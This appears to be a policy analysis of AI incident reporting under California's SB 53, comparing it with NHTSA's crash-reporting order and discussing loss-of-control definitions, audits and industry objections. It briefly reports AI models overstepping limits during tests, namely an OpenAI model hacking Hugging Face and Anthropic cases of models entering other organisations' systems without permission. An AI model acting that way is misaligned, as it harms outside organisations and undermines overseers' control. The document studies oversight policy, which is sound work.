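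The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it shows no incidents, readers will not know whether developers had none, failed to notice them or decided that the law did not cover them. Bauer-Kahan said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Snow told the hearing that OES had briefed developers on their duties and planned further meetings. The briefings may clear up some misunderstandings, but outsiders cannot learn from private meetings how OES interprets the definition.

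### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gave carmakers a much more precise reporting duty in June 2021. Its Standing General Order covered crashes in which an automated driving system, or a system that helps a human driver steer and brake, was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies had to report such a crash within one day of learning about it if someone died or went to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, an air bag inflated or a vehicle needed towing. Companies operating automated driving systems also had to report less serious crashes each month.

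A carmaker did not have to decide whether its software caused the crash or whether the crash showed an increased risk. Under the 30-second rule, it also could not leave out a crash just because the system had handed control back to the driver shortly before impact.

In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Tesla reported 273 of the 392. It had many cars on the road, and they sent it crash data automatically, while some other carmakers relied on customers to tell them about crashes. NHTSA warned against using the totals to compare companies' safety. A precise reporting trigger therefore still favored companies that monitored poorly, because they knew of fewer crashes to report.

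NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. It extended the one-day deadline to five days and limited the monthly reports to crashes with more than about $1,000 in property damage. It also stopped requiring a report on a driver-assistance crash if the only listed consequence was a vehicle needing a tow. NHTSA could reduce the number of minor reports by changing a few thresholds and the list of reportable events, without asking companies to use more judgment. The disadvantage is that a series of minor crashes can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

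Even a precise duty did not ensure a complete report. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise told NHTSA about the crash on time but left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about it. Employees had expected a video to show officials what happened, but they had connection problems while playing it and did not mention the dragging themselves.

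California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty, and later a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Ambiguity cannot explain the omission, because Cruise knew it had to report the crash, and any competent reader would have wanted to know about the dragging. A clear trigger can get a company to file a report, but the regulator still needs detailed questions and its own evidence to learn what the company left out. OES currently asks for much less detail than NHTSA.

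### Redefining loss of control

Newsom responded to the AI incidents with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. He told the Government Operations Agency to advise him by 16 November on several possible changes to the law. One would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. The order itself did not change what developers must report.

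Removing the injury requirement would close the gap that the OpenAI hack exposed, but injury is the easiest part of the current definition to check. Without that requirement, developers would have to decide what "loss of control" means every time a model did something unexpected. Both a coding agent that deletes the wrong file and an agent that breaks into a power company might count.

A broad definition could therefore produce a very large number of reports. OpenAI's representative told legislators that investigators had billions of agent actions to examine after the Hugging Face hack. If one action in a million broke a rule, a billion actions would produce 1,000 reports. OES could then have the same problem as the FDA, whose staff judged only 14% of a sample of urgent drug reports informative. A narrower definition would produce far fewer reports. Anthropic's three cases were about one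 in every 47,000 test logs, so at that rate a developer that ran a million similar tests would have about 21 incidents to report.

The same definition could also discourage developers from looking for problems. Anthropic searched its old logs voluntarily. If the law had required it to report every case it found, and a penalty or lawsuit could have followed, its lawyers might have advised against the search. Requiring developers to monitor their tests and to keep and review the logs would make that advice harder to follow.

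Legislators could list specific events, as NHTSA's order does, instead of defining loss of control in general terms. The wording would affect which incidents developers had to report. A requirement to report every model that escaped from an isolated environment would cover OpenAI's hack but not Anthropic's three cases, in which the internet connection was already open. A requirement to report every model that entered another organisation's systems without permission would cover them all. A list like this is easy to apply, but it could miss kinds of incidents that legislators had not thought of.

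Arnold and Llerena would accept more ambiguity to avoid that problem. They propose that developers report events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security. This standard targets informative reports more directly than any list, but it would leave developers less certain about what to send. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regulators to have the power to write more precise rules and revise them as they learn.

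They also propose ways to make reporting easier. The broad category of incidents would need only light reporting, and a narrower group would face more demanding requirements, much as the SEC separates material cyberattacks from other attacks. During an emergency, a developer could send a brief notice and provide the details later. Laws could also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that finding a problem would not count against them. Anonymous reports would reduce the fear of lawsuits but make it harder to check whether a particular company had reported an incident.

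### State standards and outside checks

The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they go well beyond expanded incident reporting to include baseline safety standards set by the state and independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

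State standards would reduce ambiguity about liability if they were specific. A developer would have a better idea of what the Attorney General expected and would not have to guess how a court would interpret the developer's own framework. If the standards required only "appropriate" testing, however, developers and the state would still disagree about what was required, but they would be arguing over the wording of the standards instead of the framework.

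The shutdown power could make companies less willing to report incidents. A developer that reported a loss of control would give the state a reason to shut down a product that might earn billions of dollars. Independent testers would reduce the temptation to stay silent, because they might find the incident anyway. This would work best if testers had to report their findings to the state, because a company could still hope to keep the incident private if they reported only to it.

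The Carnegie Endowment's report, published eight days earlier, also emphasises independent checks. Ziosi describes "trust but verify", in which government bodies check what companies say about their own safety practices. The report says that how to sort incident information is one of California's main choices in implementing SB 53, and that the state will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

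Sorting reports well would make a flood of them less harmful by helping OES staff find the important ones. It would do little about ambiguity of scope, because it would not tell a developer whether it had to file a report. Verification would make it riskier for developers to stay silent. Some of these ideas may reach OES directly, since Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works there.

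California has already created a voluntary form of outside checking. In September Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the July version of the bill, which may differ from the law he signed. In that version, a state commission would write minimum standards for checking whether an AI system complied with state law, and advanced standards for systems substantially safer than the law required. The state would designate the auditors best able to apply the advanced standards as "independent verification organizations". The bill did not require developers to hire them.

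Published standards would clarify what an auditor, and perhaps a court, would consider adequate. Under the July version, failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable, which should make companies less afraid of audits. But this was not a full safe harbour, because it did not rule out using audit findings as evidence in a lawsuit over some other breach.

SB 813 is unlikely to increase incident reports by much, because it sets standards for audits and does not add to what developers must report. It could leave the state with little information about the riskiest companies, since developers that expect to do well have the most reason to volunteer for an audit. If audits became common, customers might start to assume the worst about an unaudited developer, as buyers do about the unlabelled box of apples in Grossman's example. Until then, a developer could plausibly say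 it had not yet arranged an audit.

In his September order, Newsom asked for advice on making these checks compulsory. The agency considered whether verification organisations should work inside large developers' offices, and whether outsiders should verify the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. These checks could reveal incidents that a company had missed or misclassified. The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, so compulsory checks would probably have to wait until there were enough of these organisations.

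### Objections from industry

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Some of these groups may not have had time to revise their positions after the late amendments. Several technology trade associations also opposed SB 813.

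At the August hearing, OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, said the hack had depended on unusual conditions that did not reflect how customers use the company's models, and that the right response was safer testing, not less of it. His argument also applies to wider incident reporting. Developers need to run difficult tests with some safeguards turned off, and they may run fewer if every strange result could lead to a lawsuit. But the hack affected a real company that had no part in the test. A reporting duty limited to incidents that affect outsiders would not cover most experiments.

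An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all the cybersecurity problems an AI company might have. If an employee loses a laptop, the developer has had a security incident, but OES would learn almost nothing about dangerous AI from the report.

Companies that operate nationally may also object to filing similar reports in several states. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, told Mission Local that regulation should be federal. SB 53 already lets OES recognise federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to California's, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. No comprehensive federal AI law exists yet.

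The largest developers have become more supportive. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that it asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the hack. Anthropic supported SB 53, and in June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models, comparing it to aircraft regulation. Both companies can afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than smaller competitors can, so their support does not show that the new duties would be cheap for everyone.

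Guru also asked whether the law's computing threshold was too high, because one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but does not require it. A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but also smaller companies with less experience deciding what to report. California will keep its current definition until the Legislature acts, and New York and Illinois will begin applying the same definition on 1 January 2027.
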